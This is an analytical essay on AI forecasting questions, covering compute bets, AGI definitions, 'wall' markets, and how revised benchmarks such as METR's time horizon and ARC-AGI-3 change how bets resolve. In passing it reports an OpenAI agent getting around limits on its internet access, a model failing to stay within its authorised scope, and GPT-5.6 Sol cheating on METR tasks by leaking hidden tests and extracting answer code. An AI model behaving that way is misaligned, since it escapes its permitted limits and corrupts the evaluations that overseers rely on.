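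Estimates of spending are better. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity that five leading developers use. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Such totals are stronger evidence for the spending claim than the size of one run. But they include the chips that serve customers, so they could keep rising after a company had stopped pursuing larger models.

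Forecasters have also predicted the cost of the largest training run. On Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, one year's result was $178 million, above the median forecast of $128 million but within the middle half of the forecast range. Cost estimates usually use the same chip-hours as compute estimates, so they don't provide independent evidence.

### What a yes or a no implies about scaling

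The largest training run might stop growing for reasons other than a scaling wall. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. A 2024 prediction that each new GPT model would use more compute than the last would very likely have been wrong, even though OpenAI's models kept improving.

Epoch AI attributes this to the returns to post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, at a small fraction of the cost. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matched $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old post-training. Epoch AI warns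 that the tenfold saving is a rough figure from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI believes the company lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments, and was under pressure from Anthropic's better coding models. If so, OpenAI chose a smaller training run because it faced a deadline and had a cheaper alternative, and the size of that run doesn't show what a larger GPT-5 would have achieved.

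The size of the final training run also leaves out most of the compute used to develop a model. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, while the training run for its flagship model shrank. A March 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* used new evidence from two Chinese developers' stock-market listings and found that final training runs account for a minority of such spending. The rest includes experiments and runs that never became products.

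Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could scale post-training compute tenfold every four months, so it could grow from a hundredth of pretraining compute to match it in eight months. Further growth would then increase total training compute, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but has not published a compute figure, so nobody outside the company can check the prediction.

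If some company trains a model with more than 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, it will have had the money, chips and power for such a run, and its managers will have thought the run worth trying. That would refute predictions that spending would stall below that level, but the model might still be a disappointment. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer, believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Epoch AI also points out that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year.

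Compute questions are most useful when paired with questions about model capabilities. For example, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario included a figure for the largest training run of 2024, which matters for scaling only alongside his predictions of what the models would do.

### Release dates and names

Forecasters also bet on when a company will release a particular model. These questions are popular because public launches make them easy to settle. They measure the company's schedule and what it chooses to name its models.

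The name "GPT-5" used to imply a certain scale, because training compute had grown a hundredfold between earlier GPT models. Many people expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023, and it came out in August 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025, was probably an attempt at GPT-5. A question about whether GPT-5 would be released by spring 2025 resolved no, although the large training run had taken place. It would have resolved yes if OpenAI had called GPT-4.5 "GPT-5". A question with a deadline at the end of 2025 would have resolved yes because of the smaller model released in August.

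xAI's Grok 5 slipped as well. R&D World reported that the company had planned to launch it at the end of 2025, and that rumours then pointed to the first quarter of 2026. The rumoured model would have had six trillion parameters, about twice the rumoured size of Grok 4, and a training cluster of more than 200,000 chips. A missed date for a model like that might mean that the training was going badly, that the cluster was late or that the original date had been too hopeful. A release question can't tell these apart.

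Safety has since become another reason for delay. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after one of its agents got around limits on its internet access. According to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, the company also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. People who had bet on an October release stood to lose for a reason unrelated to the returns to compute.

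Withholding a model can also affect a compute question, because RAND's rules count only models with a publication date on or before 31 May 2027. If a company trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP but didn't release it because it considered the model unsafe, the question could resolve no even though the model worked.

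## What do questions about benchmark scores, general AI and a "wall" resolve on?

Questions about benchmark scores resolve on a published number, questions about general AI on a list of tasks that one system must complete, and questions about a "wall" on one person's judgement. The number is the easiest to check, but it is the furthest from what people disagree about in arguments over scaling. In every case, the market price is a forecast of what a resolver will decide, which can differ from what AI can do.

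### Benchmark scores

A typical benchmark question asks how high the best score on a test will be by a given date. The question has to specify the version of the test, the harness (the software around the model, including its tools and number of attempts), the organisation whose measurement counts, and how much a developer may spend per problem, because any of these can change the answer. For example, a question asking whether o3 would score at least 20 percent on FrontierMath would have resolved yes on OpenAI's number and no on Epoch AI's. Developers can also raise a score by letting a model reason for longer or try more often, so without a spending limit, a rising best score may reflect larger inference budgets rather than better models.

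Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) left little room for dispute because it specified the version of the benchmark and the column of the official leaderboard that would count. The contest used ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people can solve but that were very hard for AI systems at the time. The site suspended forecasting on 3 November 2025 and waited for the organisers to announce the winners. But the contest ran on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, under tight limits on computing power, and entrants could not use the closed models of companies such as OpenAI, so its result is poor evidence about what the largest models can do.

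Metaculus has an open question on the highest ARC-AGI-2 score that anyone achieves before 2027. In late October 2026, its 755 forecasters had a median of 96.5 percent, and the middle half of their forecast ran from 94.4 to 98.3. The final figure won't show a slowdown, because the score has almost no room left to rise. In June, Metaculus also listed a question on what the top score would be on 31 August 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The exact date proved useful, because Artificial Analysis moved the index to a new version a week later.

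Other benchmark questions are single lines in a long list of options, each with its own price. The table gives four options from Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*

| Option | February | April | June | State in autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 at 80% or more | – | 86% | 99% | Met, with 94% by September |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (the hardest problems) at 80% or more | – | – | 98.9% | Met, with 98% for GPT-6 Astra by OpenAI's account |
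| METR's time horizon above 20 hours | 90% | 89% | 96% | Unclear |
| The market's creator will think that computer use has improved significantly since 2025 | 87% | 81% | 93% | Open until the creator decides |

The METR option is much harder to settle than the FrontierMath ones, though it looks as exact. METR reports time horizons at success rates of both 50 and 80 percent, and the option's wording doesn't specify which. At 80 percent, the best horizon in April was only 3 hours. METR also warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a model could pass 20 hours without METR being able to show it. Traders on Manifold gave the option 90 percent in February and 96 percent a month after the warning. They probably expected METR to publish a figure anyway, or the resolver to be lenient.

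People also bet on which company has the best model. Kubinec's *Prediction markets* describes how bettors switched from OpenAI to Google during 2025 and came to favour Google for 2026. Such markets usually resolve on a public leaderboard, such as one where users vote between two anonymous answers. The choice of leaderboard matters, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, rather than a Google model, led the Artificial Analysis index in late September 2026. These markets can't test whether scaling continues, because one company would still be in first place if they all stopped improving.

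### Metaculus' two definitions of general AI

Two Metaculus questions supply many of the AGI dates that people quote. Each combines four conditions, and a single system must meet all four.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
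| Knowledge and language | 90% on Winogrande, a test of common sense in reading | At least 75% on every task in MMLU and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or code | Beat three quarters of students on the SAT's mathematics section, working from images of the pages | 90% on interview-level programming problems in APPS, with one answer per problem |
| Acting in a world | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complex model car from written instructions |

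Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. The question's author thought a typical college graduate could easily meet all four conditions, and described them as a somewhat lower bar than human-machine parity. The original wording allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which nobody could verify for a model trained on much of the web. Because of the title change, a system that met the conditions would be called "weakly general" rather than the first AGI.

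Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* copies the criteria of the harder question, including its rule that the system must be "unified", so a developer may not join a chatbot to a separate robot controller. The system must be able, for example, to explain its answers in a test or identify the parts of the car as it builds. One successful demonstration of the Turing test or the car is enough, and Metaculus' administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed.

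Either question can resolve without a demonstration if the developer confidently and credibly states that its system could meet the conditions. A committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses can also resolve the harder question by majority vote. A similar panel rules on the weaker question only if there is a dispute. Developers have been slow to make such claims. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI within 30 days of its release, and the answer was no.

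The table shows the median dates of Metaculus' forecasters.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, although benchmark scores were rising quickly. If forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI in general, the date for the harder question should also have moved later, but it moved eight months earlier between October 2025 and July 2026.

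Much of the delay probably comes from the passage of time. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 25 percent chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 9 January 2026, and it did not. A forecaster who learned nothing else would rule out the dates that had passed and rescale the remaining probability. The new median would then be the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5 percent chance of arrival. That date is about November 2028 if the probability was spread evenly between the old median and the old upper quartile, June 2030, and earlier if more of it lay near the start of that range. The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028. The harder question had much less probability on the months that had passed, so the passage of time moved its median less.

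Rapid progress should still have pulled the weaker question's date earlier, but before the autumn it mostly didn't. The question resolves only when its last condition is met, so better scores on the others don't help. Models that solve over 90 percent of FrontierMath can surely beat most school students at mathematics. But if two conditions are certain and the other two each have an independent 70 percent chance of being publicly demonstrated by some date, the chance of both is 49 percent. That date is then roughly the median, however well models do at mathematics.

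The Turing test and the Atari game are the most likely obstacles. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which somebody actively tries to make the system fail. The Loebner contest is also no longer held. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as ambiguous in March 2025. The weakly general question accepts an equivalent test, but somebody has to organise one.

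The Atari game gets little attention. About 1,800 forecasters have predicted when weakly general AI will arrive, but only 59 answered Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge*, which sets a far stricter limit of 30 minutes of play. Companies advertise scores in coding, mathematics and science, but have little reason to publish results on a game from the 1980s. A current model might already meet the condition without anybody having checked.

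Traders noticed this gap between what a system can do and what somebody has shown it can do. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one asked what would happen if no one ran the Loebner-style test but experts thought AI would pass. The market's creator answered that he would resolve yes without the test if he believed a system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed.

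The rule that one system must meet all four conditions probably matters less than these missing demonstrations. It was hard to meet in 2020, when the best programs for games, language and images were mostly separate. General models now read images, converse and operate software, so a developer could plausibly use one for all four conditions. The rule still prevents a company from using a specialised game-playing program to meet the last remaining condition.

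From late July to late October 2026, the median date for weakly general AI moved almost a year earlier, and the median for the first general AI moved about two years earlier. In those months OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and claimed to have solved a famous mathematical problem. Because both medians moved together, forecasters were more likely reacting to general news than to progress on Montezuma's Revenge. They may also think a developer is now more likely to simply declare the conditions met.

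The forecasts are hard to reconcile. Metaculus forecasters expect 28.1 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. Adding that to their median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before their median date for the first general AI. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the question on superintelligence. Still, superintelligence could arrive first only if the general AI question requires something that a superintelligence could lack, and assembling the model car is an obvious candidate.

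Other people think the harder question is too easy. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the price implied a 76 percent chance that the market's creator would not feel comfortable calling the first qualifying system AGI, but the market had only seven traders. The question's programming test, APPS, is open to a similar complaint, since Barnett had found that it accepted some incorrect programs.

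### Markets on a wall

The best-known market on whether AI has hit a wall is Manifold's *By EOY 2026, will it seem as if deep learning hit a wall*, which asks about a wall that had appeared by the end of 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz created it to formalise an X post by Rob Bensinger, who writes about the risks of AI. It resolves around the end of 2026, a year later, so people can see whether an apparent slowdown lasted. A market that closed during the pessimism of late 2024 would not have allowed this.

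Mowshowitz takes hitting a wall to mean, roughly, that progress in "underlying capabilities" has "slowed greatly compared to the pace of 2021–2023". Economic effects don't count. He will resolve the market himself based on his reading of the consensus. If necessary, he will use the best available polling and explain to respondents how he understands the term.

Commenters found several gaps in this definition. One asked whether the market would resolve yes if every new model was better than the last but took far more work and money for a small gain, and how much more it would have to take. Another thought steady improvement would mean no wall. A trader who had bet on yes replied that, under Mowshowitz's definition, AI could improve steadily and still have hit a wall if the improvement was much slower. The second commenter called that diminishing returns, and the trader conceded that most people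 don't use "wall" in Mowshowitz's sense. A fourth person expected a slowdown but could not tell whether people would judge it "greatly" or only "somewhat" slower.

The price was 50 percent according to an early comment, rose from 31 to 36 percent in a later trade, and was 23 percent by September 2024. These prices predate the disappointing pretraining runs that the press reported late that year and the reasoning models that followed. They also reflect uncertainty about both what AI would do and how Mowshowitz would interpret other people's opinions.

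People could still disagree about whether "underlying capabilities" means those of the pretrained model or those of the finished system. Under the first reading, someone could argue that a wall existed for most of the period, partly because Mowshowitz, who resolves the question, has credited OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and reasoning. Someone who prefers the second reading will cite the benchmark gains of 2025 as evidence against a wall.

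The market's comparison with 2021–2023 is hard to make under either reading, because few of the tests that people cited in 2025 existed then. METR's time horizon is an exception. In January 2026, METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Progress had sped up on that measure, and few people now describe the years to 2025 as a halt, so the market is much more likely to resolve no. That result would reflect opinion about finished systems and would not test the claim about loss.

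A smaller market has a worse problem, because its rules are the reverse of what its title implies. Manifold's *In 2026, will it be apparent deep learning hit a non-transient wall* is about a wall at some point in 2023–2025. Its creator plans to compare the best models of 2025 and 2026 in January 2027. As written, the market resolves no if 2026 brought no significant progress and yes otherwise, so rapid progress would count as evidence of a wall.

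In December 2025 the price was 21 percent. Hardly anyone thought the chance of significant progress in 2026 was that low, so the nine traders were evidently betting on the title rather than the rules. If the creator applies the rules as written, anyone who bought yes at that price will collect almost five times the stake. The creator also declined to define "significant" in advance, because the definition would depend on which benchmarks were best in 2026. The resolver can therefore choose the test after seeing the results.

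Creators of other markets have changed the meaning of a vague claim when traders asked about it. On a Manifold market about the predictions in *AI 2027*, a trader asked how the creator would judge the claim that AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches. The creator said he would look for an "established consensus" that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer. This changed the bet for anyone who had already traded, because passing a course and holding a job are different abilities, and holding a job depends partly on employers.

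A panel of judges can make a question's resolution depend less on one person. Metaculus' question on the Marcus–Brundage bet, for example, resolves according to the ruling of judges both men accept. But the judges still have to interpret vague words, and forecasters have to guess how they will do so.

### How reliable the platforms are

Forecasting platforms have been well calibrated overall, meaning that events given a probability of p percent happened about p percent of the time. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, summarises a PNAS study that found this across about one million resolved questions on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The questions covered twelve subject areas and ranged from hours to years ahead. *The knowability of the future*, a preprint of the study, adds that this calibration appears early, when information is still scarce.

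But good average calibration can hide large errors in one subject. Suppose 1 percent of all questions with a forecast of 20 percent are about AI, and half of those events happen. If the forecasts on every other subject are perfect, events at 20 percent will happen 20.3 percent of the time overall, which looks excellent. The published abstract reports systematic over- and underestimation in "highly consequential areas" and says the platforms don't provide certainty about individual events. Calibration means little for a single market on a "wall", because that market resolves only once.

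AI does seem to be a weak subject for forecasters. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that the best forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, a few months before OpenAI claimed to have solved one. A single miss like this proves little, because events with a 5 percent chance should happen one time in twenty. Repeated underestimates are stronger evidence of a bias, but they are not independent, because unexpectedly fast AI progress can make forecasts of mathematics, coding and revenue all too low in the same year. Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem.

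Who makes the forecasts also matters. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* finds that superforecasters predicted central bank decisions better than Polymarket did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this result. The comparison also covers only the meetings and days for which both sides had forecasts, and central bank decisions offer much more history to learn from than AI questions do.

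Disease outbreaks are a closer parallel, because researchers doubt that markets forecast them well. According to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026), Polymarket traders gave a 19 percent chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic in 2026 after an outbreak on a cruise ship in early May, but the price later fell to 5 percent. Traders may overreact to dramatic AI announcements in the same way, so a single price from just after a model launch deserves some caution.

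Some traders also know more than the public. Scientific American reports that Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets on María Corina Machado in the hours before she won the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize. Employees of AI companies know a model's benchmark scores before its launch. If one of them placed a bet, the price would become more accurate, but outsiders wouldn't know why it had moved.

Disputes over wording are a separate source of error. Alexander complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". He gives no example, but the reversed rule in the smaller wall market shows how a bettor could be wrong about AI and still profit. Heavy trading by people who have read the rules would push the price toward the probability of a yes under those rules. Anyone who then quoted the price as the chance of a wall would be giving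 the chance of significant progress.

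## Why do the measurements change before a question is settled?

AI models improve quickly, and good benchmarks are hard to build. Testers design a benchmark around current models, but a year or so later new models may solve nearly all of it, and by then somebody has often found mistakes in the problems or the scoring. Repairing or replacing the benchmark is good practice, but it leaves anyone who bet on the old number with a dispute. In 2026, testers repaired or replaced METR's time horizon, the hardest part of FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. On ARC-AGI-3, the same model got two very different official scores on the same day.

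### How METR measures a time horizon

The 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time, comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and security, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally METR fits a curve to the results:

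p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR gave the best public models in early 2026 time horizons of about 12 hours at 50 percent success and 1.5 hours at 80 percent. Those figures imply a shallow slope, with a β of about 0.67. A model with a 12-hour horizon would complete a 16-hour task 45 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a model with a 16-hour horizon.

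METR's tasks can barely detect that difference. Only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and if each counted as a single pass or fail, the success rate would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Repeated attempts add limited information because a model often gets the same result each time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model passed about a third every time and failed another third every time. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the main authors of the method writes that many people overstate its precision.

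### New results for old models

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It repaired or removed tasks that had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy loopholes, switched to different testing software, and then measured 14 models again.

| Model | Old horizon | New horizon | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
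| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

With METR's new tasks, the estimated time horizons of early models fell and those of recent models rose, so the trend became steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The answer to whether the horizon had doubled faster than every 100 days since 2024 would have changed from no to yes, although no model had changed. The answer to whether any model released by August 2025 had passed three hours would also have changed, because GPT-5's estimate rose above three hours. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it has no rigid rule for choosing them.

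The testing software also matters a little. On identical tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes under the old software to 164 under the new, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. According to METR, the tasks and chance account for most of the January changes.

Doublings of the time horizon may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes, so some of the rapid growth after it may have come from passing through this easier range.

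In March, METR (2026) removed an extra term from its curve fitting that had made every curve too flat and inflated the 50 percent horizons of the strongest models. The correction cut recent values by up to 20 percent. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours on 20 February, and eleven days later the correction lowered it to 11 hours 59 minutes. A bet that a model would reach 12 hours by the end of February would have won before the correction and lost after it.

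METR then tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same data. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to these choices because the model was closest to the limit of what the task suite could measure.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- |
| As first published | About 14.5 hours |
| After the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a pass | About 9 hours |
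| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only the private tasks | 7 h 11 min |

The third row looks wrong because crediting the model with more successes lowers its horizon. When a strong model fails a few trivial tasks, the formula can fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve, which then crosses 50 percent later. METR points out that most alternatives stay inside its published interval, but that interval ran from about 5 to 61 hours, so it would contain almost any threshold someone might have bet on that spring.

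### How a bet on 16 hours resolves

Suppose two people bet in January 2026 on whether METR would find a 50 percent horizon above 16 hours for an OpenAI model by the end of June. On 26 June, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted the source code containing the expected answer. The result depends on how METR scores these attempts.

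| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% interval | Above 16 hours? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the highest estimate is equivalent to nearly seven working weeks. If the bet had required the whole interval to lie above 16 hours, discarding the cheating attempts would also have produced a no. If it had required a measurement METR considers robust, nobody could have settled it, because METR says none of the three is robust. A bet on METR's public tracker could not have been settled in August either, because the tracker still had no entry for Sol. METR includes only estimates it can stand behind and may skip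 a model entirely.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which probably understates a model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Discarding those attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and counting them as successes gives models credit for finding bugs in the test. METR's usual rule suits a bet best because it is the only one of the three under which a model can't gain by cheating. However, METR believes the wording of its instructions also affects how often models cheat, so the tester can change the score even under a fixed rule.

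Whether a forecast turns out too high or too low can depend on which measurement is used. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* predicted a best horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 60 percent interval of about 15 to 40 hours. If Sol held the record at that point, the forecast would be too high if Sol's horizon were taken as 11.3 hours and too low if it were taken as 71. The choice between those figures also matters for Manifold traders who bet in June on a horizon above 20 hours.

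METR has since changed the test again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judge them. The researchers found none of the designs useful, though they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A question written in January about "METR's time horizon" at the end of 2026 must now resolve either on the earlier suite, which can't measure the best models, or on tasks that did not exist when people placed their bets.

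### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them, but when the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best AI score was below 1 percent. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra and reported two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 percent on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long session.

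The two harnesses' scores differ by 37 points, which is more than the best score any model had two months earlier, about 30 percent. A question on whether AI would pass 90 percent before 2027 resolves yes on one harness and, so far, no on the other. The higher score is a reasonable guide to what a customer could get, since people who use OpenAI's products benefit from its software. For a question about scaling, the lower score is better because the software stays the same across models.

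The ARC Prize Foundation uses the Standard score to compare models, while OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. So if a bet named only the benchmark and the foundation, each side could cite an official page for its answer.

### Errors in FrontierMath and SWE-bench

Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5 percent. In June 2026, after finding errors affecting 42 percent of the whole benchmark, Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the new Tier 4 in September. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated about 14 months after launch.

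Correcting a benchmark can change how a question resolves, as with a July 2025 question on whether any model would pass 90 percent on Tier 4 by the end of 2026. If even correct answers to the seven missing problems would have been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored at most 86 percent on the original set, and the question could never have resolved yes. On the corrected set it resolves yes. Few people would object, because the correction brought the test closer to what the bettors meant. But someone who had bet no because they suspected errors in the problems would have lost despite being right about the errors.

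SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to check whether models have fixed software bugs. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, 27.6 percent of the set, that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. In September Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

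OpenAI's figures imply that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16 percent, are defective. A model that wrote correct code but never happened to satisfy the faulty tests could therefore score at most about 84 percent. *AI 2027* had predicted 85 percent by mid-2025, and the median respondent in AI Digest's survey had predicted 88 percent by the end of that year. Both forecasts may have been out of reach for a model that had not seen the problems, although 84 percent is not a strict limit because faulty tests reject only some correct solutions. The defects don't fully explain *AI 2027*'s miss, because the best score in mid-2025 was still about ten points below 84 percent. A reader commenting on tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, was already citing that shortfall as evidence against the scenario.

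Faulty tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so neither a low score nor a high one is easy to interpret. For example, a future question on whether a model will pass 95 percent could resolve yes because models have memorized the answers.

### Ceilings, leaks and new editions

Once models reach a test's ceiling, the test can't show whether progress is slowing or speeding up. METR began warning on 8 May 2026 that time horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it released new tasks 196 days later.

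| What happened after 8 May | Best horizon on 20 November |
| --- | --- |
| Progress stopped | 16 hours |
| The horizon doubled every 196 days, as in the trend since 2019 | 32 hours |
| The horizon doubled every 89 days, as in the trend since 2024 | 74 hours |

The old suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so METR could not have reliably told these cases apart. The available measurements would have been the same whether a sceptic or a proponent was right about the rate of progress in those months.

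Leaks are harder to detect. *How to game the METR plot* points out that when the best horizons were between one and four hours in 2025, METR's data had only 14 tasks in that range, with publicly known topics. A company could raise its models' horizons by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. Opus 4.6's lower horizon on private tasks looks like a sign of this, but METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, whose tasks are public, and Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them where Opus 4.5 never did. However, Opus 4.6 also does unusually well at similar optimisation tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, though nobody outside the company can rule out a leak completely.

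Automatic scoring of long tasks has a related weakness. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16 percent of them illegitimate. If a question had been resolved on the automatic scores, those illegitimate runs would have counted as successes.

An index that combines many benchmarks can change whenever someone adds a model or a test. Anthropic uses such an index to compare its current rate of progress with earlier years. The company's report on its Haiku 5.5 model put progress since October 2025 at 1.7 times the earlier pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put it at 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. A question with a threshold of 1.8 would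 resolve differently depending on which report was used, although both describe the same company at nearly the same time. METR's 95 percent interval, 1.5 to 2.8, contains both figures.

The shape of the trend also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support an argument for a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders have to trust METR on much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

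Readers can also miss a new version of a test. Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* lists GPT-6 Astra at 73.5 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The best score on the original OSWorld at the end of 2025 was 72.6 percent. These scores come from different tests, but someone who overlooked the "2.0" could conclude that computer use had barely improved in nine months. Held-out loss is also hard to compare, because it changes with the tokenizer and the test text. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small, and that the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the company's curve is a measurement artefact.

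### What protection costs

The usual remedy is to name a version of the test and a fallback in case the testers withdraw it. This would have prevented the argument over GPT-5's horizon, because the bettors would have named the original suite. It would not have protected the 12-hour bet, because METR corrected its mistake within version 1.1. For that, the bettors would also have had to specify a version of the analysis code, which METR publishes, and accept a result based on a figure METR had withdrawn. Each fallback is one more term to negotiate, and a bettor who expects the main test to be withdrawn will try to get a fallback that favours them.

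Old models may also be impossible to test again. METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, and some of the oldest would have needed major changes to the software that connects them to the tasks. Any estimate of the trend since 2019 therefore still relies on results from the first suite for the earliest models.

Freezing a private set of problems protects better against leaks, but it means fewer people can spot mistakes. Epoch AI's problems, most of which are unpublished, had errors for months before the correction. Every test of a closed model also sends the problems to the company that runs it, so the tester has to trust the company not to keep them.

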